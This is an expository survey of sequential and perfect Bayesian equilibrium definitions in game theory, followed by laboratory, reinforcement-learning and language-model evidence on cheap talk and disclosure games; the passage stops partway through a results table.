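Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, gave the oldest and strictest of the standard answers. They required every choice to be optimal given a belief about how the game has gone so far, including at information sets that play never reaches. To connect these beliefs to the strategies, they supposed that players make small random mistakes, or trembles, so that every action has positive probability. Play can then reach every information set, and Bayes' rule determines every belief. The equilibrium beliefs are the limits of these beliefs as the probability of a mistake goes to zero.

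Write σ for the players' strategies and p for their beliefs. The assessment (σ, p) is consistent if there is a sequence of strategies σ¹, σ², … with three properties:

- Each σᵐ gives positive probability to every action at every information set.
- Bayes' rule, applied to σᵐ, yields the beliefs pᵐ.
- As m grows, σᵐ approaches σ and pᵐ approaches p.

A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is consistent and sequentially rational. The strategies in the sequence don't have to be optimal, since their only purpose is to generate beliefs.

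The belief after an unexpected move depends on the relative frequency of different mistakes. Suppose a firm plans to stay out of a market but enters by way A with probability ε and by way B with probability ε². An incumbent who sees an entry should believe it was by way A with probability ε/(ε + ε²), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. If the two mistakes are equally likely, the limit is one half. Consistency allows any belief in this example.

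The same is true of a sender who knows the state and sends one message. For any belief p(ω) that the receiver might hold after an unused message, suppose the sender in state ω sends that message by mistake with probability ε·p(ω)/μ(ω), where μ(ω) is the prior. The joint probability of state ω and the message is then ε·p(ω). These probabilities add up to ε, so the receiver's posterior is exactly p(ω). (If p(ω) is zero in some states, suppose the mistake has probability ε² there. The posterior then converges to p(ω) as ε goes to zero.) Every weak PBE of such a game is therefore a sequential equilibrium when there are finitely many states, messages and actions.

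Consistency restricts beliefs more in games with more players or more steps. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2*, identifies two restrictive features: mistakes at different information sets are independent, and all players derive their beliefs from the same sequence, so they agree about which mistakes are more likely.

Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium. The proof starts with a restricted game in which players must choose each action with at least some small probability. This game has a Nash equilibrium by the usual existence theorem. As the minimum probability shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges, along with the accompanying beliefs. The limit is a sequential equilibrium, and it also satisfies Selten's trembling-hand perfection, which requires strategies to be optimal against the small mistakes and not just in the limit. For almost all payoffs, Selten's concept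 and sequential equilibrium give the same outcomes.

The definition of sequential equilibrium does not carry over to games with a continuum of actions, because no strategy can give every action positive probability. González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez (2010), in *On the Notion of Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, mention auctions as the outstanding example. Even in finite games, finding a suitable sequence of mistakes can take a lot of work, which is one reason economists use PBE instead.

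### Two guards and an alarm

Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that consistency was not completely intuitive, and offered a justification based on what they called structural consistency. A belief is structurally consistent if Bayes' rule would produce it from some single conjecture about the other players' strategies. They claimed that all consistent beliefs are structurally consistent, but Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that some are not.

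A small example shows the difficulty. Two guards each have a door to lock, and an alarm rings in the manager's office unless both doors are locked. In equilibrium both guards always lock up, but one night the alarm rings. Suppose each guard forgets with probability ε, independently of the other. Then the probability that only the first forgot is ε(1 − ε), the probability that only the second forgot is the same, and the probability that both forgot is ε². As ε shrinks to zero, the manager's belief after hearing the alarm approaches one half for each guard alone and zero for both together, so this limiting belief is consistent.

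However, no single pair of strategies produces it. If each guard sometimes forgets, independently of the other, then both will sometimes forget on the same night. The manager can rule out a double lapse only by assuming that one of the guards never forgets, but would then know that the other was to blame.

Kreps and Ramey considered letting the manager combine several conjectures, for example by supposing that a coin toss decides which guard forgets. This avoids the contradiction but makes the guards' behaviour correlated, although they act independently in the game. In *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, Bonanno (2010) reports that Kreps and Ramey also found a game in which every sequential equilibrium violates structural consistency, and quotes their conclusion that "no single alternate notion" of consistent beliefs "seems ideal". Their correction leaves the definition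 and the existence result intact, but removes the main argument that beliefs derived from mistakes are also reasonable explanations of what happened.

Milchtaich (2023), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, keeps only the explanations that involve no unnecessary deviations. In the alarm example there are two, that the first guard forgot and that the second did. Each is structurally consistent, and Milchtaich proves that every belief Kreps and Wilson allow is an average of such explanations. He then requires a player's action to be optimal under all of them, so a theorist can't support an equilibrium by choosing a convenient explanation. Some games have no equilibrium that meets this requirement. For example, if the manager wants to dismiss whichever guard was at fault, no action is optimal under both explanations.

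### What weak PBE lets through

Weak PBE can even fail subgame perfection, the older test for empty threats. González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez give a game that works like the entry example, except that player 1 first decides whether to enter the market and then chooses between way A and way B. Player 2 sees that player 1 has entered but not which way player 1 chose. If player 1 stays out, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. The table gives the payoffs after entry, with player 1's first.

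| Player 1's way of entering | Player 2 fights | Player 2 accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose that player 1 stays out but would choose B after entering, and that player 2 would respond to entry by fighting, which is optimal given her belief that player 1 has chosen A. Entering and choosing B would give player 1 a payoff of 1, no more than staying out, so player 1 has no reason to enter. This is a weak PBE, although player 2's belief contradicts player 1's plan. But player 1's choice between A and B begins a subgame, and B is better there whatever player 2 does. The subgame's only Nash equilibrium is B followed by accommodation, so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium player 1 enters and gets 2.

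Sequential equilibrium gives the same answer. Player 1 chooses A only by mistake, so after an entry the probability of A approaches zero. But the answer changes if the modeller draws the game with a single choice between staying out, A and B. Mistakes towards A can then be far more common than mistakes towards B, so the threat to fight is part of a sequential equilibrium. Wolitzky notes that sequential equilibrium is sensitive to the details of the tree, which determine the mistakes that players can make.

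Weak PBE also lets players ignore Bayes' rule after the first unexpected move. Battigalli describes a game in which player 2 sees such a move, chooses to continue, and then has to choose again without learning anything new. Her belief about player 1's type should be the same both times. Weak PBE allows it to change, as though her own decision to continue were evidence about player 1.

### Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions

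Fudenberg and Tirole's *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (1991) gave the definition that most later work uses as its reference point. The definition covers multi-stage games with observed actions and independent types. Nature first draws each player's type independently, and each player sees only their own. The players then act simultaneously in each stage, and everyone sees all the actions before the next stage begins. For example, a group of firms might each know only their own costs and set prices every month.

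Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium: Consistency Conditions for Practical Definitions*, summarises the conditions on beliefs, which apply both on and off path:

- Players use Bayes' rule from one stage to the next wherever it applies. Suppose that firm B has surprised everyone, and that firm C now believes B has low costs with probability 0.3. If a low-cost B would cut its price next month with probability 0.8 and a high-cost B with probability 0.2, C's belief after a price cut must be 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.
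- Beliefs about different players' types are independent. C's view of A's costs can't depend on which costs B turns out to have.
- A player's action can change beliefs only about that player's own type. Game theorists call this "no signalling what you don't know". Suppose that A and B are each equally likely to have low or high costs, and that A charges a low price with probability 0.8 if its costs are low and 0.2 if they are high. After a low price from A, C must believe that A has low costs with probability 0.8, even if B did something unexpected in the same month. C can form any opinion of B.

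Weak PBE would allow C to believe anything about A as well, because the two prices together had probability zero.

Under these conditions, everyone who sees a surprise also draws the same conclusion from it. Battigalli gives a three-player example of what can happen without them. Player 1 makes an unexpected move, and players 2 and 3, who have identical information, form different beliefs about player 1's type. Player 3 then changes her mind after an unexpected move by player 2, who knows no more about player 1 than she does. Battigalli's minimal definition of PBE permits this because it requires only that players apply Bayes' rule whenever their current beliefs give the observed moves positive probability, and that they learn nothing from their own actions. To exclude this behaviour, Battigalli also assumes that players with the same information have the same beliefs, and that one player's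 action reveals nothing about another's type.

Every sequential equilibrium satisfies Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions for PBE. Wolitzky notes that their PBE coincides with sequential equilibrium in two-stage games, such as signalling games, and in games where no player has more than two possible types. In other games, sequential equilibrium can be stricter.

Fudenberg and Tirole's definition does not apply when players' types are correlated or some actions are hidden. It also leaves out a growing group of models in which the sender arranges for the receiver to see evidence.

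### A sender who does not know the state

Watson's main example is a model of this kind. The state is 0 or 1, with equal probability. The sender does not observe it, but chooses an experiment, which specifies the probability of each of two outcomes, 0 and 1, in each state. The receiver sees the experiment and its outcome, then takes a safe or a risky action. Her payoff from the safe action is 0, and her payoff from the risky one is 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The sender wants her to take the risky action in both states. Let the sender's payoff be 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't.

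If the receiver assigns probability q to state 1, the risky action is worth q − 2(1 − q) to her, and she is willing to take it when q is at least 2/3. Economists usually solve the model by treating each experiment as a fixed part of the game, working out the receiver's response, and then picking the best experiment for the sender.

That experiment, which Watson calls e*, always gives outcome 1 in state 1 and gives it half the time in state 0. After outcome 1, the probability of state 1 is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, which is just enough for the receiver to take the risky action. Overall, she takes it with probability 3/4. No experiment can do better, because her posteriors must average to one half, so a posterior of at least 2/3 can occur with probability at most (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4.

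The game also has a weak PBE in which the sender reveals everything by choosing an experiment whose outcome always matches the state. The receiver takes the risky action only after outcome 1, which happens half the time. If the sender chooses any other experiment, the receiver believes that the state is 0 after every outcome that could occur in state 0. She then takes the risky action only when the outcome proves that the state is 1. No other experiment can therefore give the sender more than 1/2, so full disclosure is optimal.

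The receiver's belief after a deviation to e* is strange. She becomes certain that the state is 0, even though she knows the experiment's probabilities and outcome 1 makes state 1 more likely. She does so because she treats the choice of e* as bad news about the state, although the sender had no information about the state when choosing it.

The same belief also supports any experiment that always comes out as 1 in state 1 and comes out as 1 with probability r in state 0, where r is between 0 and 1/2. The sender gets 0.5 + 0.5r and the receiver gets 0.5 − r. No deviation gives the sender more than 0.5, so each of these experiments is part of some weak PBE. Weak PBE therefore predicts only that the sender's payoff is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the receiver's between 0 and 0.5.

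If the sender can choose from only finitely many experiments, sequential equilibrium rules out the strange belief. A sender who doesn't know the state must choose e* by mistake with the same probability ε in both states, so the posterior after outcome 1 is 0.5ε/(0.5ε + 0.25ε) = 2/3. Sequential equilibrium is not defined when there are infinitely many experiments, as in the usual model.

Modellers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the order of nature's moves. Suppose nature draws the experiment's outcome first, and the state only after the receiver has acted. The receiver's belief about the state then concerns a future move, and weak PBE already requires that belief to match nature's probabilities. Watson describes a four-player game in which no reordering works for every player. He also objects to the approach in principle, because two descriptions of the same strategic situation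 shouldn't lead to different predictions.

Many published papers leave the issue open. Watson looked at ten articles on senders and designers published in the five leading general-interest economics journals in 2022 and 2023. In his assessment, one did not formally define its version of PBE, and seven did not analyse a fully specified game, which he says is also true of one of his own early papers. The omission is often harmless, because the authors clearly have e* or something like it in mind. But a main result in a 2021 paper by Daniel Krähmer relies on a construction similar to the full-disclosure equilibrium, so the choice of definition can affect published conclusions.

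### What "whenever possible" could mean

González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez explain why it is hard to extend Bayes' rule to every game. Their example has the same structure as the story of the guards, except that the second guard now sees whether the first has locked up. Both guards plan to lock their doors whatever happens, but the alarm rings. Can the manager believe that both forgot? The alarm had probability zero, so in one sense Bayes' rule does not apply. But the second guard planned to lock up even if the first forgot, so if Bayes' rule is applied after the first guard's lapse, the probability that both forgot is zero. They find this second way of applying the rule more natural, but think that a general definition based on it would be difficult to use.

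González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez propose a simpler rule instead. An information set is regular if a player who moves later can always tell whether play has passed through it. Each regular information set begins a smaller game, in which nature first draws the player's position according to the player's belief. A simple PBE is an assessment that is a weak PBE in every one of these smaller games. Every simple PBE is subgame perfect, and the rule removes the threat to fight in the two-step entry game. The rule is easy to check, and they suggest that it extends naturally to games with a continuum of actions. But they acknowledge that it selects unreasonable strategies in some games. The manager can still believe that both guards forgot, and the receiver in Watson's example can still believe that e* is bad news.

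#### Rankings of plausibility

Bonanno's definition starts with a ranking instead of probabilities. It orders all the possible histories of the game, meaning sequences of moves, from most to least plausible. A further move can never make a history more plausible. At every information set, at least one action leaves plausibility unchanged, and nature's moves always do. The ranking must then fit the assessment in two ways:

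- Players give positive probability to exactly those actions that leave plausibility unchanged.
- A player who has to move gives positive probability to exactly the most plausible histories in the information set.

Bonanno calls the two conditions on the ranking AGM-consistency, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose theory describes how a rational person should revise beliefs after learning something that contradicts them. Within each level of the ranking, probabilities must also follow Bayes' rule.

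In the story of the guards, the most plausible history is the one in which both lock up. A history in which the first guard forgets is less plausible. It remains equally plausible if the second guard then locks up, as the strategy prescribes, but becomes less plausible if the second guard also forgets. A manager who hears the alarm therefore assigns zero probability to both guards having forgotten.

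Bonanno proves that his PBE is always subgame perfect and that every sequential equilibrium satisfies his definition, so every finite game has a PBE in his sense. Constructing a ranking is usually easier than finding a sequence of mistakes, and researchers have since built an algorithm on the definition.

The ranking permits some beliefs that mistakes could never produce. For instance, a player may regard two unexpected actions as equally surprising after some histories but not after others, even though the players who took those actions could not tell the histories apart. With trembles, each mistake has the same probability throughout an information set, so the relative probability of two mistakes can't vary in this way. Bonanno's definition also allows the strange belief in Watson's example, because it lets "state 1, then e*" be less plausible than "state 0, then e*", although the sender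 can't distinguish the two states.

#### Independence between strategies

Battigalli proposed a stricter condition in 1996. It begins with a conditional probability system, which gives the probability of every event given every other event, even one that had probability zero at the start. These probabilities must obey the chain rule, so if X is part of Y and Y is part of Z, the probability of X given Z equals the probability of X given Y times the probability of Y given Z. Battigalli also requires independence, meaning that information about only one part of the players' strategies must not change beliefs about the rest.

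Independence rules out both the manager's belief in a double lapse and the receiver's belief that e* is bad news. Watson reports that the condition is weaker than Kreps and Wilson's consistency in general, but equivalent to it in games with "observable deviators". In equilibrium, the condition implies subgame perfection.

The drawback is that independence takes a lot of work to check. A game with only four decisions, each between two actions, has 16 combinations of strategies and 65,535 events to condition on. Watson thinks that checking independence is about as hard as finding a suitable sequence of mistakes, and says this is why economists have not adopted the condition in applications.

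### Plain consistency

Watson's own condition is a more practical form of the same idea. It treats a belief as a probability distribution over complete strategies, including nature's. Divide these strategies into two parts, L and R, and suppose that a player considers the parts independent. The player then learns two facts, that L is in some set E_L and that R is in some set E_R. Plain consistency requires the new belief p′ about L to be

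p′(L in X) = p(L in X | L in E_L)

for every set X, whenever p(L in E_L) is above zero. This holds even if the fact about R had probability zero. A surprise about one part is no excuse for abandoning Bayes' rule on the other.

In the experiment game, let L be nature's choices and R the sender's. When the receiver sees e* and outcome 1, she learns that the sender chose e*, which she had thought impossible. She also learns that nature's choices make e* come out as 1, which had probability 3/4. Bayes' rule applies to nature's choices, so her belief in state 1 must be 2/3.

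Full disclosure is then no longer an equilibrium. Suppose the sender deviates to an experiment that always produces outcome 1 in state 1 and produces it with probability 0.49 in state 0. After outcome 1, the receiver assigns probability 1/1.49, or about 0.671, to state 1. This is above 2/3, so she strictly prefers the risky action, and the sender gets 0.745 instead of 0.5. By raising the 0.49 toward one half, the sender can get arbitrarily close to 0.75. Any equilibrium must therefore give the sender 0.75, which only e* does.

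Watson proves a general result for games in which a sender may first learn something about the state and then chooses a message, a piece of evidence or an experiment. After an unexpected move, the receiver can hold any belief about the sender's strategy, as long as she considers only strategies that could have led to what she observed. Given the strategy, she must use Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about nature's choices. A deviation can therefore reveal at most what the sender knows.

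Suppose the sender in the experiment game has a private test that identifies the state correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the sender unexpectedly chooses e* and it comes out as 1, the receiver might think only a sender with a bad test result would do this. Her belief in state 1 would then be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 1/3. If she thinks only a sender with a good result would do it, her belief is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. She can hold any belief between these two, so she cannot be certain of the state. If the sender knows the state, as in cheap talk, the condition does not restrict the receiver's belief after an unused message.

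Plain consistency concerns only how a player updates between their own successive information sets. An analyst can impose it everywhere or only where it matters, and it also applies to infinite games. A moderate version, which covers only information that separates into a fact about L and a fact about R, is enough to guarantee subgame perfection in finite games. But two players with the same information can still disagree after an unexpected move, because the condition does not compare beliefs across players.

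### How the definitions fit together

Watson proves that, in finite games, several of these conditions can be ordered from strongest to weakest. Every sequential equilibrium satisfies Battigalli's independence, which implies plain consistency. Plain consistency implies its moderate version, which implies what Watson calls minimal consistency. Minimal consistency requires each player to use Bayes' rule between consecutive information sets where the rule applies to the other players' strategies as a whole, which is still more than weak PBE requires.

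Bonanno's definition and simple PBE do not fit into this sequence because they require more agreement between players than plain consistency does but do not update separate parts of the strategies separately. In an example from Watson, player 2 chooses c, d or e with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Player 3 moves only if player 1 has made an unexpected choice and player 2 has not chosen c. Plain consistency requires player 3 to assign probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 to d and 3/4 to e. Neither Bonanno's definition nor simple PBE requires these probabilities.

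| Concept | Games it covers | Always subgame perfect? | Belief that e* is bad news | What an analyst has to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak PBE | All | No | Allowed | Bayes' rule on path |
| Simple PBE | All | Yes | Allowed | Weak PBE from each regular information set |
| Bonanno's PBE | Finite | Yes | Allowed | A plausibility ranking, and Bayes' rule within each level |
| Fudenberg and Tirole's PBE | Observed actions, independent types | Yes | Game not covered | Each player's type separately, stage by stage |
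| PBE with plain consistency | Finite and infinite | Yes, in finite games | Excluded | Separate parts of the strategies, between consecutive information sets |
| PBE with Battigalli's independence | Finite | Yes | Excluded if experiments are finite in number | Probabilities given every possible event |
| Sequential equilibrium | Finite | Yes | Excluded if experiments are finite in number | A sequence of mistakes |

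The strictest concept is not always the best choice. Watson takes no position on how widely to apply plain consistency, and notes that some analysts may want to allow more beliefs. But the experiment game is a strong reason to exclude beliefs that attribute knowledge to a player who has none, because without that restriction the theory predicts little about how much the sender reveals.

### Mediators after a surprise

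The revelation principle lets theorists replace any conversation with a mediator who collects honest reports and recommends actions. With one informed sender and one receiver, the principle also holds under the stricter equilibrium concepts. Every state has positive probability and the sender reports honestly, so any recommendation the mediator might make is on path, and Bayes' rule determines the receiver's belief after it.

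In longer games, a player can receive a recommendation that they had considered impossible. Watson finds this problem in a model that Myerson published in 1983, in which a player with private information chooses the mediator's rule. Suppose player 1 unexpectedly chooses a rule that recommends a certain action to player 2 only if player 1 reports being type X. Player 2 sees the rule and becomes certain that player 1 is not type X. Myerson's conditions then don't restrict what player 2 does after receiving that recommendation, even though player 2 will receive it if player 1 is type X and reports truthfully. Watson concludes that neither Myerson's equilibrium nor later work in this tradition requires sequential rationality.

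Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, studied whether the principle holds when players must also act optimally after surprises. Under sequential equilibrium, it fails in general, because richer communication allows some outcomes that are impossible with a mediator who only takes reports and recommends actions. It still holds under sequential equilibrium in several important classes of games, including those with a single player and those where players have hidden actions but no hidden information. It also holds in all multistage games under a more permissive version of PBE, which derives beliefs from a conditional probability system instead of from mistakes.

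## 1992 to 2026: how people and learning programs play

A PBE requires each player to know how the others would behave in every situation. People playing a game for the first time in a laboratory don't know this, and in cheap talk they may not even know what the messages mean. In a survey of experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out that a sender in Crawford and Sobel's game could follow the theory by announcing which interval contains the state, but that this is not an obviously natural way to talk. They suspect that players will find it harder to coordinate on an equilibrium in this game, where their interests differ, than in one where their interests coincide.

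### Cheap talk in the laboratory

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) reported the first direct test of Crawford and Sobel's theory. Senders disclosed more when their preferences were close to the receivers', and the receivers' actions matched the state less often as preferences moved apart. Both results agree with the theory, but the design made it hard to tell one equilibrium from another. States and actions both ran from 1 to 4, so a receiver who learned nothing would do equally well choosing 2 or 3. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) points out that a receiver who breaks this tie by matching the message will appear, half the time, to be paired with an honest sender. Each pair also played three rounds together, which gave the players some reason to protect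 their reputations.

Cai and Wang's own experiment avoided both problems. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability, and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the state, while the sender wanted an action d higher than the state. Three sessions at UCLA, with 28, 32 and 32 participants, produced 1,110 plays. The computer assigned the roles at random in each round and never paired the same two people twice.

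Cai and Wang compared play with the most informative equilibrium, whose outcome is also a PBE outcome. The table gives three correlations for each value of d, each with the equilibrium prediction first and the observed value second.

| d | States that share a message in equilibrium | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
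| 1.2 | 1 and 3; 5, 7 and 9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | All | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

All three observed correlations fall as interests diverge, which is the theory's main prediction. But except when d is 0.5, senders reveal more and receivers rely on messages more than they would in equilibrium, which economists call overcommunication. It is clearest when d is 4, because babbling is then the only equilibrium and all three correlations should be zero.

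Overcommunication does not always lead to better decisions. When d is 1.2 or 2, messages follow the state more closely than the theory predicts, but actions follow it less closely. Some receivers believe senders who exaggerate, and others correct for exaggeration when the sender is telling the truth.

With d at 4, the average payoff over both roles was 51.4 points, close to the equilibrium prediction of 50.5, but the payoffs for each role were further from the prediction. Senders earned 36.9 instead of 29.5, and receivers earned 65.8 instead of 71.6. Receivers could have expected about 71.6 by ignoring the messages and choosing 5 every time, so they lost points by responding to the messages as they did. The messages did contain information, and receivers who interpreted them correctly would have earned more than 71.6.

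Overcommunication has proved hard to remove. Cai and Wang gave senders only a noisy indication of the state, to test whether receivers were deferring to experts, but this made no noticeable difference. They also found no clear learning over 31 rounds, although the players saw the state, the message, the action and both payoffs after each round. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour in Taiwan in a game with five states and a simpler one with three.

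*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) tested whether senders exaggerate partly because a high number is easy to pick from a menu. When senders wrote their own text instead, exaggeration and overcommunication both persisted. Free text made the outcomes more efficient, and senders gained more from it than receivers did.

### Costly messages and refinements

In experiments published in 1992 and 1993, Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested whether people reach the PBE that a refinement selects. They used games with costly messages, similar to beer and quiche. Players often settled on the equilibrium that the intuitive criterion selects, but with other payoffs they moved towards the one it rejects.

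The difference depended on how senders behaved in the early rounds. In the beer-quiche game, inexperienced senders might choose the breakfast they like. Receivers then learn that quiche comes from weak senders and start to duel anyone who chooses it, so weak senders switch to beer. Play reaches the equilibrium that the criterion selects, although nobody has reasoned about which types could gain from an unexpected message. If the payoffs instead lead weak senders to start with beer and strong senders to start with quiche, receivers learn that beer comes from weak senders.

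Jeffrey Banks, Colin Camerer and David Porter (1994) tested increasingly strict refinements in a series of games, each with one equilibrium that passed a given test and another that failed it. Experienced players tended towards the equilibrium that passed when the test was no stricter than about the intuitive criterion. The evidence for stricter tests was less clear. These experiments support the intuitive criterion as a prediction of play in some games, but they give little evidence that people follow its reasoning.

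### Silence about facts that the sender could prove

If a sender can prove the state, theory predicts that unravelling will reveal everything. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this with 324 people, who each played 45 rounds. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. In the only sequential equilibrium outcome, which is also the only PBE outcome, senders report every number above 1, and receivers guess 1 when the sender says nothing.

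Senders reported more than 90 per cent of 4s and 5s and more than 80 per cent of 3s, but only 44.5 per cent of 2s and 11 per cent of 1s. After silence, receivers who got no feedback between rounds guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average. A sender with a 2 could therefore expect to do better by hiding it. Jin and colleagues conclude that this unpredicted silence was the best response to receivers' actual guesses.

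Receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, even given how senders actually behaved. In extra sessions with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 on average when the sender stayed silent, but the hidden numbers averaged 2.6. Multiplying the stakes by ten did not significantly change the share of possible earnings that receivers lost, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

Feedback helped one group of participants, who learned the secret number after every round. By the last 15 rounds, their guesses after silence were almost accurate on average. Senders in this group also reported more 2s. Without feedback, and with each person always in the same role, there was no significant trend after the first few rounds. Jin and colleagues therefore doubt that unravelling will be complete in markets such as housing and cars, where people buy rarely and have few chances to learn.

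Oddly, feedback helped here but made no clear difference in Cai and Wang's experiment. One possible reason is that receivers here have only silence to interpret, and they can learn what it usually means by seeing a few hidden numbers. In cheap talk they have to learn a separate meaning for each message, and senders can change those meanings at no cost.

In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth (2019) tried two other remedies. In one, pairs of receivers could chat for up to a minute before each receiver guessed. In the other, the instructions described a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. Neither significantly lowered the guesses after silence. Unlike Jin and colleagues, they also found that senders made mistakes. Senders with intermediate numbers would have earned more by disclosing them more often.

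### Why people tell and believe too much

One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. Vincent Crawford applied this idea to communication games, starting with an honest sender and a receiver who believes everything. The next sender exploits this receiver by reporting the state plus d, which is the action the sender wants. The next receiver expects this and subtracts d from the message. Each further step is a best response to the one before, but no player considers the whole sequence.

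Cai and Wang could assign about 75 per cent of their participants to one of these types. Their data for d = 4 show a mix of types among senders who said "5". In 44 per cent of these cases the state was 1, as it would be for a sender who added 4 to the truth, and in 29 per cent it was 5, as it would be for an honest sender. The average state behind the message was 3.25, so a receiver who took it literally would guess too high on average, and one who subtracted 4 would guess too low.

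A good fit does not prove that people reason this way. Cai and Wang also fitted a quantal response equilibrium, in which players have correct beliefs about each other but sometimes make mistakes, less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. It explained the pattern of communication well too.

Senders might also dislike lying. With the lying costs in Kartik's model, senders inflate their claims much as they do in the laboratory. But Blume and colleagues describe related work by Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani in which senders also inflate their claims when receivers are naive, so researchers cannot tell from exaggeration alone whether senders dislike lying or receivers are naive.

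The receivers' earnings are more informative. If senders disliked lying and receivers understood this, receivers would benefit from the messages and would never earn less than they would by ignoring them. In Cai and Wang's experiment with d = 4, they earned less than that. In the disclosure experiments, senders cannot lie, yet receivers still think too well of those who say nothing. A dislike of lying may explain some of what senders reveal, but receivers must also be making mistakes.

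Jin and colleagues looked for the source of those mistakes by asking participants what they believed. On average, senders accurately estimated how receivers responded to silence. But receivers thought that senders reported only 27 to 32 per cent of 2s, well below the true rate, and also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. They therefore overestimated how many of the hidden numbers were 2s and 3s. Many participants had played both roles, so the same people could predict how others would respond to their silence but misread the silence of others. Participants answered after all the rounds were over and earned nothing for accuracy, which makes their answers weaker evidence than their choices, but individuals' guesses were correlated with their stated beliefs.

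Some receivers guessed wrong even when the number was on the screen. Jin and colleagues used these errors to estimate how much confusion and generosity towards the sender affected guesses. These two factors alone left a gap of 1.2 to 1.4 between the predicted and actual average guess after silence. Allowing for naive beliefs reduced the gap to between 0.09 and 0.24. The amount of naivety is much less certain. For participants with fixed roles and no feedback, the data fit beliefs anywhere from 4 to 59 per cent of the way from correct to completely naive.

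Mistaken beliefs are therefore the explanation with the best direct support, at least for receivers in disclosure games. Limited reasoning could be one cause of these beliefs. In both kinds of experiment, participants mainly failed to meet the requirement that beliefs follow from the other player's actual strategy. They often responded sensibly to what they believed.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

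A learning program doesn't need to reason about the other player. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, records the rewards and gradually favours the actions that have brought the highest rewards. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two such programs play a version of the uniform-quadratic example with six states. The sender's program estimated the reward from each message in each state, and the receiver's program estimated the reward from each action after each message. Both experimented at random, less and less over time. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias.

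Most runs settled on a Nash equilibrium, which in cheap talk means a PBE outcome. At intermediate levels of bias, the sender's messages were as informative as in the best equilibrium, or as in the second best when the bias was large enough to make the sender nearly indifferent between the two. This is a reason for caution in making the usual assumption that players will find the most informative equilibrium, although the programs came much closer to that equilibrium than to babbling.

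Condorelli and Furlan say that their programs fit human behaviour better than equilibrium does, because people communicate slightly less than in the most informative equilibrium. Cai and Wang's results for moderate conflict support this claim about people if we measure how closely actions follow states, but contradict it if we measure how closely messages follow states, as Condorelli and Furlan do for their programs. People also keep communicating when babbling is the only equilibrium, whereas the programs generally stop.

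Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, paired a learning sender with a receiver who always knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally. They proved that if such a sender settles on a strategy, it must be close to a PBE strategy. When the two players' interests coincide, babbling cannot last. Suppose the sender uses one message slightly more often in a certain state. The receiver's response to that message moves slightly towards the state, which rewards the sender for using it there, and the difference grows. Learning therefore rules out babbling in this case, which the standard restrictions on off-path beliefs cannot do.

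With 21 states, the sender always ended up conveying at least 98 per cent of the useful information, even when it began by babbling. But it never reached complete honesty in the simulations, even when it started there. The sender's program keeps experimenting, so any message might be random, and the receiver learns to respond cautiously. The sender then gains by exaggerating in extreme states, and it ends up using the same messages for the most extreme ones.

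When the sender is biased, no outcome is stable. In the simulations, the sender typically used one message for all states above some threshold. Below it, each state had nearly its own message, but the sender kept switching to the message for the state just above. The receiver kept reinterpreting the messages, so the switching never ended and almost no information was lost. Both players did better than in any equilibrium of the one-shot game. These results require the receiver to notice every change in the sender's code at once, or at least to learn faster than the sender. Condorelli and Furlan's two programs learned at the same speed, and their play became stable.

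### Language models

In 2022, Meta's Cicero, which combines a language model with strategic reasoning, reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances before moving. Babichenko and colleagues mention it as an example of AI research on games resembling cheap talk, and name PBE as the appropriate solution concept. But Meta judged Cicero by its results against people and did not compare its play with a PBE. Diplomacy is also an awkward test of a theory about hidden states, as this report uses the term, because everyone can see the board and players mainly conceal their intentions.

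In 2026, *Truthful AI Advisors* tested eight language models as senders in the uniform-quadratic example and collected 39,569 messages. Each model saw the state, the bias and the payoff rule. The receiver was a statistical procedure that estimated the state from the message. The table compares the informativeness of the models' messages with that of the most informative equilibrium, on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for complete revelation. It omits one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which too often failed to reply in the required format.

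| Bias | Intervals in the finest equilibrium | Informativeness in that equilibrium | Informativeness of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
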